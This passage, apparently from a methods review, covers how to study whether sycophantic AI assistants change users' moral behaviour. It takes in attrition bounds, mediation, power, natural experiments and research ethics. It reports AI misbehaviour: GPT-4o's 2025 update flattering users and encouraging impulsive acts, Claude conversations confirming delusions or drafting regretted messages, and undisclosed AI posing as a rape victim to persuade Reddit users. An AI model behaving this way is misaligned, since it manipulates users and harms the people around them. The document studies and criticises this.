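| Removes 10 neutral users who did not apologise | 32 of 80 (40%) | 45 of 80 (56%) | −16 points |
| Removes 10 neutral users who apologised | 32 of 80 (40%) | 35 of 80 (44%) | −4 points |

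The second and third rows give the *worst-case bounds*. They need no assumptions about who left, but here they are too wide to show whether the effect is positive or negative. The last two rows give *Lee bounds*, named after the economist David Lee. These remove scores from the group with the higher response rate until the two rates match, taking the highest scores for one bound and the lowest for the other. The resulting range, −16 to −4 points, applies to people who would have answered whichever assistant they used. It assumes that flattery made some people leave but made nobody stay who would otherwise have left.

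Even modest differences in attrition matter when effects are small. If the completion rates in study 4 were the rates of answering the final survey, calculating Lee bounds for a comparison with the no-AI group would mean trimming about 6% of that group, from either the highest or the lowest scores. With normally distributed scores, this could shift the group's average by 0.13 standard deviations in either direction. An estimated effect of 0.20 would then have bounds of about 0.07 and 0.33, before allowing for sampling error.

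### Why mediation does not prove a mechanism

Researchers who find an effect usually want to know how it came about. In *mediation analysis*, they estimate how much of it passes through some other variable, called the mediator. With G for the assigned assistant, M for the mediator and Y for the outcome, the equations are:

M = aG + error

Y = c′G + bM + error

The indirect effect is a × b, and c′ is the direct effect that remains. Ibrahim and colleagues' mediator was the gap between how well people felt understood by others and by the AI. The gap was 0.56 points in the neutral group and 0.13 in the sycophantic group, and it accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction between the groups. The difference that remained after adjusting for the gap was not significant (p = .13). The researchers concluded that satisfaction fell because the AI made participants feel almost as well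 understood as the people in their lives did.

The numbers do not establish this. The remaining 59% of the effect is larger than the part that the gap accounts for, and failing to reach significance does not make it zero. More fundamentally, people were randomly assigned an assistant, but not how well they felt understood. Random assignment therefore supports the assistant's effect on the gap (a), but not the gap's effect on satisfaction (b). Someone whose friends were unkind that month would feel less understood by them and be less satisfied with seeing them, whatever the assistant did. The gap and satisfaction would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

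Overlapping mediators also make the results harder to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues report that feeling understood mediated 59% of the narrowing in the gap between AI and close others as sources of advice, while the perceived helpfulness of the conversations mediated 48% and positive mood 34%. These add up to 141%, so they cannot be separate shares of one effect. A person who enjoys a conversation is likely to score high on all three.

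The same caution applies to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), in which Guingrich and Graziano studied 183 people and proposed that seeing a chatbot as humanlike mediates its social effects. Changing the mediator directly would give stronger evidence. To test feeling understood as a mediator, researchers could compare two assistants that take no side, one that accurately restates the user's feelings and one that doesn't restate them. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues did something similar when they varied listening separately from storytelling.

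### When finding nothing is informative

The trials by Ibrahim et al., Fang et al. and Kirk et al. all produced null results, in which the groups did not differ significantly. How informative these results are depends on how small an effect each study could have detected.

With no earlier answers to adjust for, the sample-size formula for the doorstep experiments becomes n = 15.7/d² in each group, so halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The standard error of d is about √(2/n). A difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and for 80% of studies to pass that threshold, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

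| Effect (d) | People needed per group | People to recruit per group if 15% will leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 74 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,850 |

Testing several outcomes with a correction increases these numbers.

If Fang and colleagues divided their 981 participants equally, 327 people used each type of voice or text. Without adjustment for earlier answers, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of these groups would have had about a 72% chance of being statistically significant. The chance would have been only 31% when comparing two combinations of voice and conversation type, with 109 people in each. The trial is therefore fair evidence against large effects of voice, but it could easily have missed small effects of particular combinations.

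Kirk and colleagues' null result is much more informative because its confidence intervals exclude all but very small average effects of warmth over four weeks. Between people who used warmer and colder versions of an AI, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to +0.10). These results don't show how either group would have fared without an AI.

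An *equivalence test* makes this reasoning formal. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, such as 0.2 in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data are incompatible with an effect of −0.2 or lower and with an effect of +0.2 or higher. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error rate.

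For study 4 by Ibrahim and colleagues, we calculate a 90% interval that extends about 0.13 on either side of each estimate, assuming four equal groups of 341.

| Outcome | Estimate (d) | Approximate 90% interval | Within ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.14 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | −0.16 to 0.10 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | −0.21 to 0.05 | No |

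None of the three differences was significant. We can be fairly confident that three weeks of sycophantic conversations, compared with neutral ones, did not change humility or social time by as much as 0.2, but they may have left people feeling somewhat less understood by others. We cannot rule out a change as large as 0.1 in any of the three outcomes.

The choice of limits therefore matters, and they should be set before the results are known. Akbulut and colleagues planned their study around a smallest effect of interest of 0.30, which is larger than either of the significant effects in the table for study 4. For apologies, even an effect of 0.1 may matter. If half of users would normally apologise after a quarrel, a fall of 0.1 standard deviations in the underlying tendency would reduce that to 46%, or 40,000 fewer apologies for every million quarrels. A trial would need about 1,700 people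 in each group still answering at the end to have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of that size if the true effect were zero.

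## From paid studies to ordinary use

*External validity* is how far a result holds for people, settings and times other than those studied. Even a trial large enough to rule out an effect of 0.1 would include only people who talked to an assistant because a researcher asked and paid them to. Someone who has just received an angry message from a friend opens the app for a different reason, and the conversation may affect them differently.

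### What a paid study changes

A paid online study differs from ordinary use in at least five ways, and each could make an effect look larger or smaller than it is.

| What differs | Why the study might show too large an effect | Why it might show too small an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Paid participants read every reply with care | Few of them rely on an assistant heavily or are in a crisis |
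| Who picks the subject | Everyone discusses a quarrel, which most users seldom do | The quarrel may be old, and the participant's mind made up |
| How long people stay | Participants finish chats they would otherwise have abandoned | Some users go on for far longer than any study asks |
| Whether the model remembers | An assistant that remembers past quarrels might point out a pattern | An assistant that knows the user may flatter more |
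| What is at stake | Ticking a lower number costs nothing | A user afraid of losing a friend may want reassurance more |

Who takes part in a study matters most if the harm falls on a small group. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for signs of emotional involvement in their conversations. Most users showed most of these signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations, but a few showed them in more than half. Suppose a flattering assistant lowers willingness to apologise by half a standard deviation in 2% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it. A study of 800 people would include about 16 affected users, and researchers could not identify them.

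Anthropic's figures imply that fewer than 1% of conversations with Claude ask for advice about a relationship (12% of 6%). To estimate the effect of having the app, researchers therefore need to combine the measured effect of one conversation about a quarrel with how often users have such conversations.

How long participants use an assistant can bias a study's result in either direction. In the four-week trial by Phang and colleagues and Fang's team, participants had to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day, and most did little more. Outside trials, some users exchange hundreds of messages with an assistant in a single conversation. The assistant in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues lacked memory. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that memory sometimes made flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

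These biases shift results in different directions and by unknown amounts, so researchers cannot correct for them by calculation. They have to study people who are not being paid to chat.

### Remorse on Reddit

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied unpaid Reddit users who had behaved badly online. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the team worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities. When a community removed a comment that a language classifier also rated as toxic, the researchers invited its writer to talk to a chatbot about their online behaviour. Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 (12%) agreed, and the researchers randomly chose which of them a chatbot would contact.

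The typical conversation had three messages from each side. The first chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment, and many users became defensive or found the chatbots condescending. A second set had a more casual tone and asked about online behaviour in general. Some self-reflection appeared in 34% of conversations with the second set, compared with 12% with the first, and some hostility appeared in 11%, compared with 29%. Several people expressed remorse or said they would do better.

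In the four weeks after moderators removed one of their comments, people assigned to a chatbot did not differ significantly from the control group in how toxic their comments were or in whether they had another comment removed. Those who had reflected on their behaviour did not change more than those who hadn't.

Foote and colleagues offer several explanations. People may have said what they thought the chatbot or the researchers wanted to hear, or they may have meant it and then fallen back into old habits. Users with the worst records also had the most hostile conversations, so the remorseful ones may have had little bad behaviour to correct. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect, with fewer than 900 people divided among five kinds of chatbot and two control groups. It also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models.

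The people and the aim also differed from those in paid persuasion studies, so we can't attribute the null result to the lack of payment. But researchers who looked only at the transcripts would have reported a success.

### Taking the assistant away

Most experiments give people an assistant, but in a *deactivation experiment*, researchers pay randomly chosen existing users to stop using a product and compare them with users who carry on. Economists have used this design to study Facebook and Instagram. It suits products that many people already use, because it measures the effect on their established habits.

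In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). To qualify, participants had to already use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations to detect messages sent from other devices. The researchers could detect use of a different assistant on a phone only if participants reported it.

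The control group gave up AI for one day, instead of not at all, to reduce demand effects and uneven dropout. Everyone had signed up to abstain and did so at least briefly, so control participants had less reason to see themselves as the group expected to show no effect.

Both groups answered surveys before and during the two weeks. The table gives the difference between the groups' changes, in standard deviations.

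| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI, compared with one | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | 0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling supported by other people | 0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | 0.13 | No, but the gap grew over the two weeks |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |

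The effect on loneliness was small, with a 95% confidence interval (calculated from the p-value) of about −0.19 to −0.01. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the group that had abstained for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16.

These participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and a fifth said they had never used AI for social purposes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that even practical use displaces contact with people. When they asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI. Someone who can't ask an assistant about a quarrel with a friend may likewise ask a sister, who knows the friend and may take the friend's side.

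Uneven dropout weakens the result. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the 14-day group completed the survey, compared with 74% of the control group. By the later follow-up, the figures were 76% and 66%. The bonus may explain the gap, because participants received $80 for completing 14 days and $5.71 for completing one. Calculating Lee bounds at two weeks would require removing about 14% of the 14-day group, which could shift its average by 0.25 standard deviations. Bounds on the change in loneliness would be narrower, but if first and last scores had a correlation of 0.8, the shift could still be about 0.16. Both shifts are larger than the estimated effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after giving more weight to people who resembled those who had left, but this works only if they measured whatever made people leave.

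The outcomes are also self-reports from people who knew they had given up AI. At the later follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group, but the ChatGPT usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. Some people may have switched from other assistants or been less willing to share their records, but they may also have overstated how much they had cut back.

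The experiment estimates the effect of removing *all* AI assistance for two weeks, among people who would accept $40 a week to give it up. The result combines the effects of losing flattery, losing good advice, having more free time and whatever people did instead of using AI. It can't show what would happen if people kept the assistant but it flattered them less. The researchers also didn't measure moral conduct directly, and meeting more people gives someone more opportunities both to be kind and to quarrel.

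That last possibility would complicate a deactivation experiment on apologies. Suppose 100 people with AI have 20 quarrels in two weeks and apologise after 10 of them, while 100 people without it have 30 quarrels and apologise after 14. The group without AI has made more apologies but has a lower apology rate (47% against 50%). Its extra quarrels may also be too mild to call for an apology. Researchers could avoid comparing different sets of quarrels by asking everyone to name an unresolved quarrel before the experiment begins, then checking what became of it.

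### Nudging people to use it

Researchers often can't make people use an AI assistant or stop them from using one. In an *encouragement design*, they encourage a randomly chosen group to use one, with a reminder or a free subscription, and let everyone decide for themselves. They then compare everyone who was encouraged with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used the assistant.

Suppose 10,000 people have recently fallen out with a friend, and half of them receive a message suggesting that they talk it over with an AI assistant. There are three kinds of people among the 10,000.

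| Kind of person | Share | Apologise without the message | Apologise with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult the assistant anyway | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Consult it only if they get the message | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Never consult it | 50% | 54% | 54% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 47% |

Researchers see only the bottom row and how many people in each group used the assistant, which is 20% without the message and 50% with it. They can't tell which kind of person anyone is. But if the message changes apologies only by changing who uses the assistant, it makes no difference to people whose use it does not change. Let *c* be the share who use the assistant only if they get the message, and *E* the average effect of use on them. Then:

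overall difference = 0.2 × 0 + *c* × *E* + 0.5 × 0 = *c* × *E*

difference in use = (0.2 + *c*) − 0.2 = *c*

Dividing the first line by the second leaves *E*, so:

effect on those who comply = overall difference / difference in use

Here that is −3 / 0.30, or −10 percentage points, matching the fall from 50% to 40% in the table. Comparing users with non-users among people who got the message would instead give 40% against 54%, a gap of 14 points, partly because people who never consult an assistant were already more willing to apologise.

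The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Chance alone decides who gets the message.
- The message raises use, and nobody who would have used the assistant stays away because of it.
- The message affects apologies only through use of the assistant.
- One person's message does not affect whether another person apologises.

The third is the most likely to fail, because a message that mentions a quarrel may itself remind people to apologise. If it raised apologies by one point in every row, the overall difference would be −2 and the estimated effect −6.7. The one-point error becomes more than three points because the difference is divided by 0.30.

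The design also needs many people. Detecting a fall from 50% to 47% with 80% probability takes about 4,400 people in each group. If everyone did as they were told, the fall would be from 50% to 40%, and about 390 per group would be enough. The result applies only to people the message persuaded to use the assistant, not to heavy users, who would have consulted it anyway.

The same division can adjust the deactivation result for people who broke the rules. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group had abstained throughout. If nobody in the control group would have gone two weeks without AI, the effect of complete abstention on loneliness is about −0.10 / 0.81, or −0.12. The control group's 92% compliance rate is not used because it refers to a single day. But Zhao and colleagues counted even one message as breaking the rules. Someone who lapsed once on the last day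 had almost the full effect of abstaining, so −0.12 probably slightly overstates the effect.

### What companies can test and see

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users one version of an assistant and the rest another. With a million people in each group, it could detect an effect of 0.004 standard deviations, and users could talk about whatever they liked. OpenAI's tests compare ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. These show whether users like a reply and come back, but not what they do afterwards, such as whether they ring a friend. A company could add a survey a week later, though Phang and colleagues argue that users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being.

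Phang and colleagues instead linked ordinary use to survey answers. They analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations with automated classifiers, so that no person had to read them. They also received 4,076 replies to a short survey and linked each to the user's account. Respondents who considered ChatGPT a friend sought support or expressed affection in their conversations more often. However, only about 400 respondents held most of their conversations in English, which the classifiers required.

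Their results also show why patterns in usage logs can be misleading about cause. On the platform, most signs of emotional involvement were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice produced more of these signs. Platform users who wanted an emotional conversation had probably chosen voice. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial, which weakens its findings.

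Outsiders can do something similar by asking users for their data. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 237 of them also donated their chat histories. Because people may withhold their most embarrassing conversations, the study corrected for missing chats with a statistical model of who donates.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring moral conduct. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment*, which they define as a user coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Since a user's values are rarely clear from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when an assistant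 declares a user's partner "toxic" or writes a break-up message word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. Users rated conversations with this potential more positively than average, which is a reason not to rely on ratings in an A/B test.

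Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements, but people whose values have shifted may not notice or mention it.

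They regard these rates as probable lower bounds, because people who regret a message may not return to tell the assistant. That is plausible, but classifier errors could also inflate the rates. Wrongly flagging one conversation in 5,000 would produce 300 false cases, more than the total found. The classifier came within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, but that test is too coarse to show how well it detects events this rare.

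A log usually ends before the user acts. The user who cancelled on the birthday dinner asks for a message to the friend, copies it and closes the app. The company can't see whether the user sent it, rewrote it or decided against it, or how the friend reacted. Users who return to report what happened are an unusual group. Suppose 600 users send a drafted apology, and it goes well for 500 and badly for 100. If 5% of those with good outcomes and 30% of those with bad outcomes come back to report them, the log will contain 25 successes and 30 failures, which is a failure rate of 55% when the true rate is 17%.

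A company could contact a random sample of consenting users a few days after they discussed a quarrel with its AI and ask what they did. If the company had also randomly chosen which of two replies each user received, this would provide most of what a paid study lacks.

### When a product changes overnight

When a company changes its assistant for everyone, researchers can use the change as a *natural experiment*, in which an event outside their control alters what people are exposed to. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive acts. The company added corrective instructions late on 27 April and began a rollback the next day that took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

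OpenAI had not identified the problem in its tests before the release. Users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version, and the release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI based its decision on the users' reactions.

To measure the update's effect, researchers would need to compare ChatGPT users with a group who didn't receive it, such as people who used another company's assistant. ChatGPT users' behaviour might have changed anyway, because the update was live mostly over a weekend, when people may see more of their friends and have more time to quarrel and make up. If willingness to apologise fell from 4.8 to 4.6 among ChatGPT users and from 4.8 to 4.7 among the others, the estimated effect would be −0.2 − (−0.1) = −0.1 points. This *difference-in-differences* calculation assumes that, without the update, both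 groups would have changed by the same amount.

Researchers would need to know which version answered each user and when, and which users discussed a quarrel with it. They would also need the same people's answers or actions from before, during and after those few days, so a panel would have to have been in place before the update arrived. Asking people weeks later would not work, because by then many had read about the flattery.

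The panel would have to be large. If 10,000 ChatGPT users each had three conversations a day and asked for relationship advice as often as Claude users do, they would have about 650 such conversations in three days. That would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one on repair intentions in the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, but not one half that size. The real effect could well be smaller, because the update replaced a model that already tended to affirm its users, while Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval.

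OpenAI was better placed than anyone else to measure the update's effect, because it had tried the update on a small number of users before the release. If those users were chosen at random, the company could have asked them and a similar group without the update what they had done about recent quarrels. Weekends and news reports would not have skewed the comparison, since they would have affected both groups.

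Without such data, studies of other updates cannot easily separate the effects of an update from changes in who gives feedback. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares public reviews of successive versions of the Character AI app. It did not follow individual users, so a change in ratings may mean only that different people wrote reviews. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of disempowerment became more common in conversations that users had rated, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models. They do not attribute the rise to the models, because it unfolded over months and the people giving ratings may also have changed.

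Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, used the dates more systematically. They analysed about a year of logs from 167,062 users of a website that gave free access to ChatGPT and recorded the conversations. The site switched to newer versions of GPT on known days. Other influences on users mostly change gradually, so a sudden bend in a trend on one of those days suggests that the new version caused it. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were, and found that the trend bent downwards at all three switches they could study.

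Other measures of variety gave less consistent results. In an analysis of the most active 1% of users that accounted for differences between individuals, all six estimates indicated less variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. The measures are also based on what people typed to a chatbot, and someone can write about fewer moral ideas without treating anyone worse.

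They suggest that outside researchers build a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. With users' consent, the extension could remove flattery for a random half of them and leave it in for the rest. Participants would still use their own assistant, choose their own topics and keep their usual habits, and researchers would no longer have to wait for a company to make a mistake.

### From individuals to a society

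Even a perfect experiment on individual users may not predict what happens when everyone uses an assistant. Suppose each party to a quarrel has a 50% chance of apologising, independently of the other. Then 25% of quarrels end without an apology from either side (0.5 × 0.5). If one party consults a flattering assistant and their chance falls to 40%, the share of quarrels without an apology rises by 5 percentage points, to 30% (0.6 × 0.5). If both do, it rises by 11 points, to 36% (0.6 × 0.6). People also respond to each other. A friend who never gets an apology may stop offering them, or an assistant may persuade the friend to forgive without one.

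To measure such effects, researchers would have to randomise whole groups, such as student residences, and count what happens between the people in them. Because people in the same residence influence each other, the number of residences would matter more than the total number of people.

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) explore the question with a mathematical model based on *indirect reciprocity*, the idea that people help those with a good reputation and so have a reason to earn one. Whether this sustains cooperation depends on the social norm onlookers use to judge others, for example whether they consider it wrong to refuse help to someone who has refused to help others.

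The researchers first measured the norms of 21 language models. They gave each model 43,200 short descriptions of someone who helps or refuses to help another person, along with the recipient's reputation, and asked whether the person deciding to help was good or bad. Nearly all the models rated helping a good person as good and refusing to help one as bad. Their ratings differed when the recipient had a bad reputation. The table shows four norms that theorists have studied, all of which give the same judgments when the recipient is good.

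| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing to help a bad person is | Share of occasions on which people help, in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

The last column comes from a simulated population of 100 agents. Helping lowers the helper's payoff and raises the other agent's by five times as much. Each agent always helps, never helps, or helps only those it considers good, and agents tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Onlookers judge every act by the norm. Shunning does badly because anyone who deals with a bad agent is judged bad too, so bad reputations spread.

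Most of the language models fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, and in most families the newer versions were closer to Simple Standing. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging. Those percentages assume that everyone has the same opinion of each agent. When agents keep their opinions to themselves and can disagree, Llama's norm leads to almost no cooperation, while norms close to Image Score still sustain a moderate amount. Image Score ignores the other person's reputation, so onlookers have less to disagree about.

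These percentages are based on language models' answers, not on measured effects on people. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have since been replaced, and Pires and colleagues found large differences even between versions from the same company, so the results may not apply to current models. Their main calculations also assume that everyone consults the same language model and fully adopts its judgement, which they say nobody has yet tested in this setting. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, though, advice moved people's answers only part of the way. To find out how far people adopt these norms, researchers could ask participants to judge someone who refused to help a person with a bad reputation, have a random half discuss the case with an assistant, and ask everyone to judge a new case a week later.

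## The ethics of exposing people to a harmful model

To test whether a flattering assistant makes people slower to apologise, researchers have to let some participants use one. If the assistant does have this effect, the study will make those participants behave slightly worse, which may hurt people outside the study. For example, the experiment might lead a participant who missed a friend's birthday dinner not to apologise. The friend has not consented to the experiment and may never learn that it took place.

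In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, about 400 people discussed a real quarrel with the affirming assistant. If half of them would otherwise have apologised, affirmation caused the whole difference in repair intention (d = −0.26), and the effect carried over fully to behaviour, then only about 40% would have apologised, or 40 fewer people. The true number was probably much lower, because some of the quarrels may have been long over, intentions only partly predict behaviour, and the researchers explained the manipulation at the end of the session. The disapproving assistant could also have done harm, because some of the 400 people who talked to it may have become more willing to apologise to someone who had mistreated them.

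### What the rules require

American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report. A national commission published it in 1979 after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. The commission named three principles. *Respect for persons* means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, *beneficence* means keeping risks low and making sure the likely benefits justify them, and *justice* means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

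The Common Rule, a US federal regulation last revised in 2018, turns these principles into procedures. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must approve most studies before they begin. Researchers must normally obtain *informed consent*, which means telling people the study's purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, and that they can stop at any time. Many exceptions apply only to studies with *minimal risk*, where harm is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine medical and psychological tests.

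Full disclosure would ruin many of the experiments in this field, because people who know that a chatbot may make them less apologetic will monitor their own behavior. Under the Belmont Report, researchers may withhold information only if the study requires it, the undisclosed risks are minimal, and they plan a *debriefing* where appropriate, in which they tell participants what they did and why, and correct any false beliefs they created. The American Psychological Association's ethics code also forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause severe emotional distress. It requires psychologists to explain any deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data. Experimental economists are stricter, and their journals have long refused most studies that deceive participants.

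The Common Rule also exempts some "benign behavioral interventions" from most of its requirements. These must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. If they involve deception, participants must agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on chatbots with undisclosed incentives, treated the concealment as authorised deception and revealed the incentive at the end of the session. A study of lasting moral harm fits this exemption badly, because the more confident researchers are that an assistant will change people for the worse, the harder it is for them to call the experiment benign.

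These rules do little to protect the friend. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is someone a researcher interacts with or obtains identifiable private information about. The friend might qualify if the participant tells the assistant the friend's name and secrets, but not because the participant might fail to apologise. Federal regulators have taken the privacy of such third parties seriously. In 2000 they suspended research at Virginia Commonwealth University after an investigation prompted by a father's complaint that a questionnaire for twins had asked his daughter about his health. But the criteria for approving a study concern risks to its subjects, so a committee worried that the friend won't get an apology has to go beyond them.

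Companies that test their own products with their own money are mostly outside these rules. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it to all their research. Psychologists who belong to a professional association must follow its code even when they work at a company, but software engineers running A/B tests have no such code. Other laws limit what companies can do to users. For example, the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. Some companies have set up reviews voluntarily. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments under a Google DeepMind ethics committee chaired by independent academics, though a committee inside a company is less independent than one outside it.

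### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment in which Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. Facebook left out some posts containing positive words for one group and some containing negative words for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of any one viewing. Each group had a comparison group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

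People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand written (d = 0.02) and used negative words slightly more often. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect.

Kramer and colleagues treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Critics replied that nobody who accepts such a policy expects an experiment on their mood. Journalists found that Facebook had added the word "research" to the policy only four months after the experiment. Users could not opt out, and Facebook did not tell them afterwards that they had been in an experiment. Anyone who used the site in English was eligible, so the participants may have included teenagers and people with depression. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its ethics committee did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run it independently and Hancock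 had seen only the results.

Kramer, a Facebook employee, said the team had wanted to test the common worry that friends' good news makes people feel left out, and apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and others defended the research. They argued that Facebook already filtered everyone's feed, and that punishing a company for studying the effects and publishing the results would encourage others to experiment in secret.

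The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an expression of concern but did not retract the article. It said that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out, but noted that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule. The law professor James Grimmelmann disagreed in part, arguing that Maryland law extends the rule to all research on people in that state. Facebook introduced an internal review process later in 2014.

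The effect of Facebook's week-long experiment on users' emotions was so small that serious harm to many of them is unlikely. But people can still object to being experimented on without their consent, even if the experiment has no effect. Facebook could easily have met part of that objection by sending everyone an explanation afterwards.

### Undisclosed AI on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They broke the forum's rules by not disclosing that an AI had written the comments. In some comments, the AI posed as people such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In one version of the experiment, a model guessed users' gender, age,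 ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the arguments. The researchers falsely told the AI that the users had consented.

In a draft report, the researchers estimated that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. They told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum's members in April.

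A university ethics committee warned the researchers beforehand that the project would be exceptionally challenging. It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The moderators also objected that people had come to the forum to talk to other people, and that the experiment was unnecessary. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on posts copied from the same forum, without sending the replies to anyone there.

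The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university formally warned the lead researcher. At first it also said that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands, and the researchers then decided not to publish. The ethics committee promised to review studies more strictly and to involve online communities before future experiments.

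Other studies show that the researchers could have avoided parts of the deception. Participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but they had agreed to take part in a study. Foote and colleagues asked Reddit users for consent first, though only 12% accepted, and a rate that low can make the sample less representative. But no research question about AI persuasion required a false story about surviving rape.

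### Safeguards in studies of AI influence

The most elaborate corrections come from an experiment in which researchers deliberately persuaded people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In three of the four studies, the AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The table compares this experiment's safeguards with those in three studies from earlier sections.

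| Study | What participants knew beforehand | Main limit on harm | What they learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | They would discuss a real conflict with an AI | Only low-stakes conflicts | Which stance the AI had taken, and that it was not a real judgement of them |
| Teng and colleagues | The number of rounds, the length and the follow-up | Moderate wrongdoing by strangers | No debriefing described |
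| Akbulut and colleagues | A cover story, such as testing an investment platform | Invented charities, funds and supplements | The truth, in a video and a text, followed by a compulsory quiz |
| Costello and colleagues | The information might be inaccurate | No real social media posts | That the AI might have lied, followed by a correction of its false claims |

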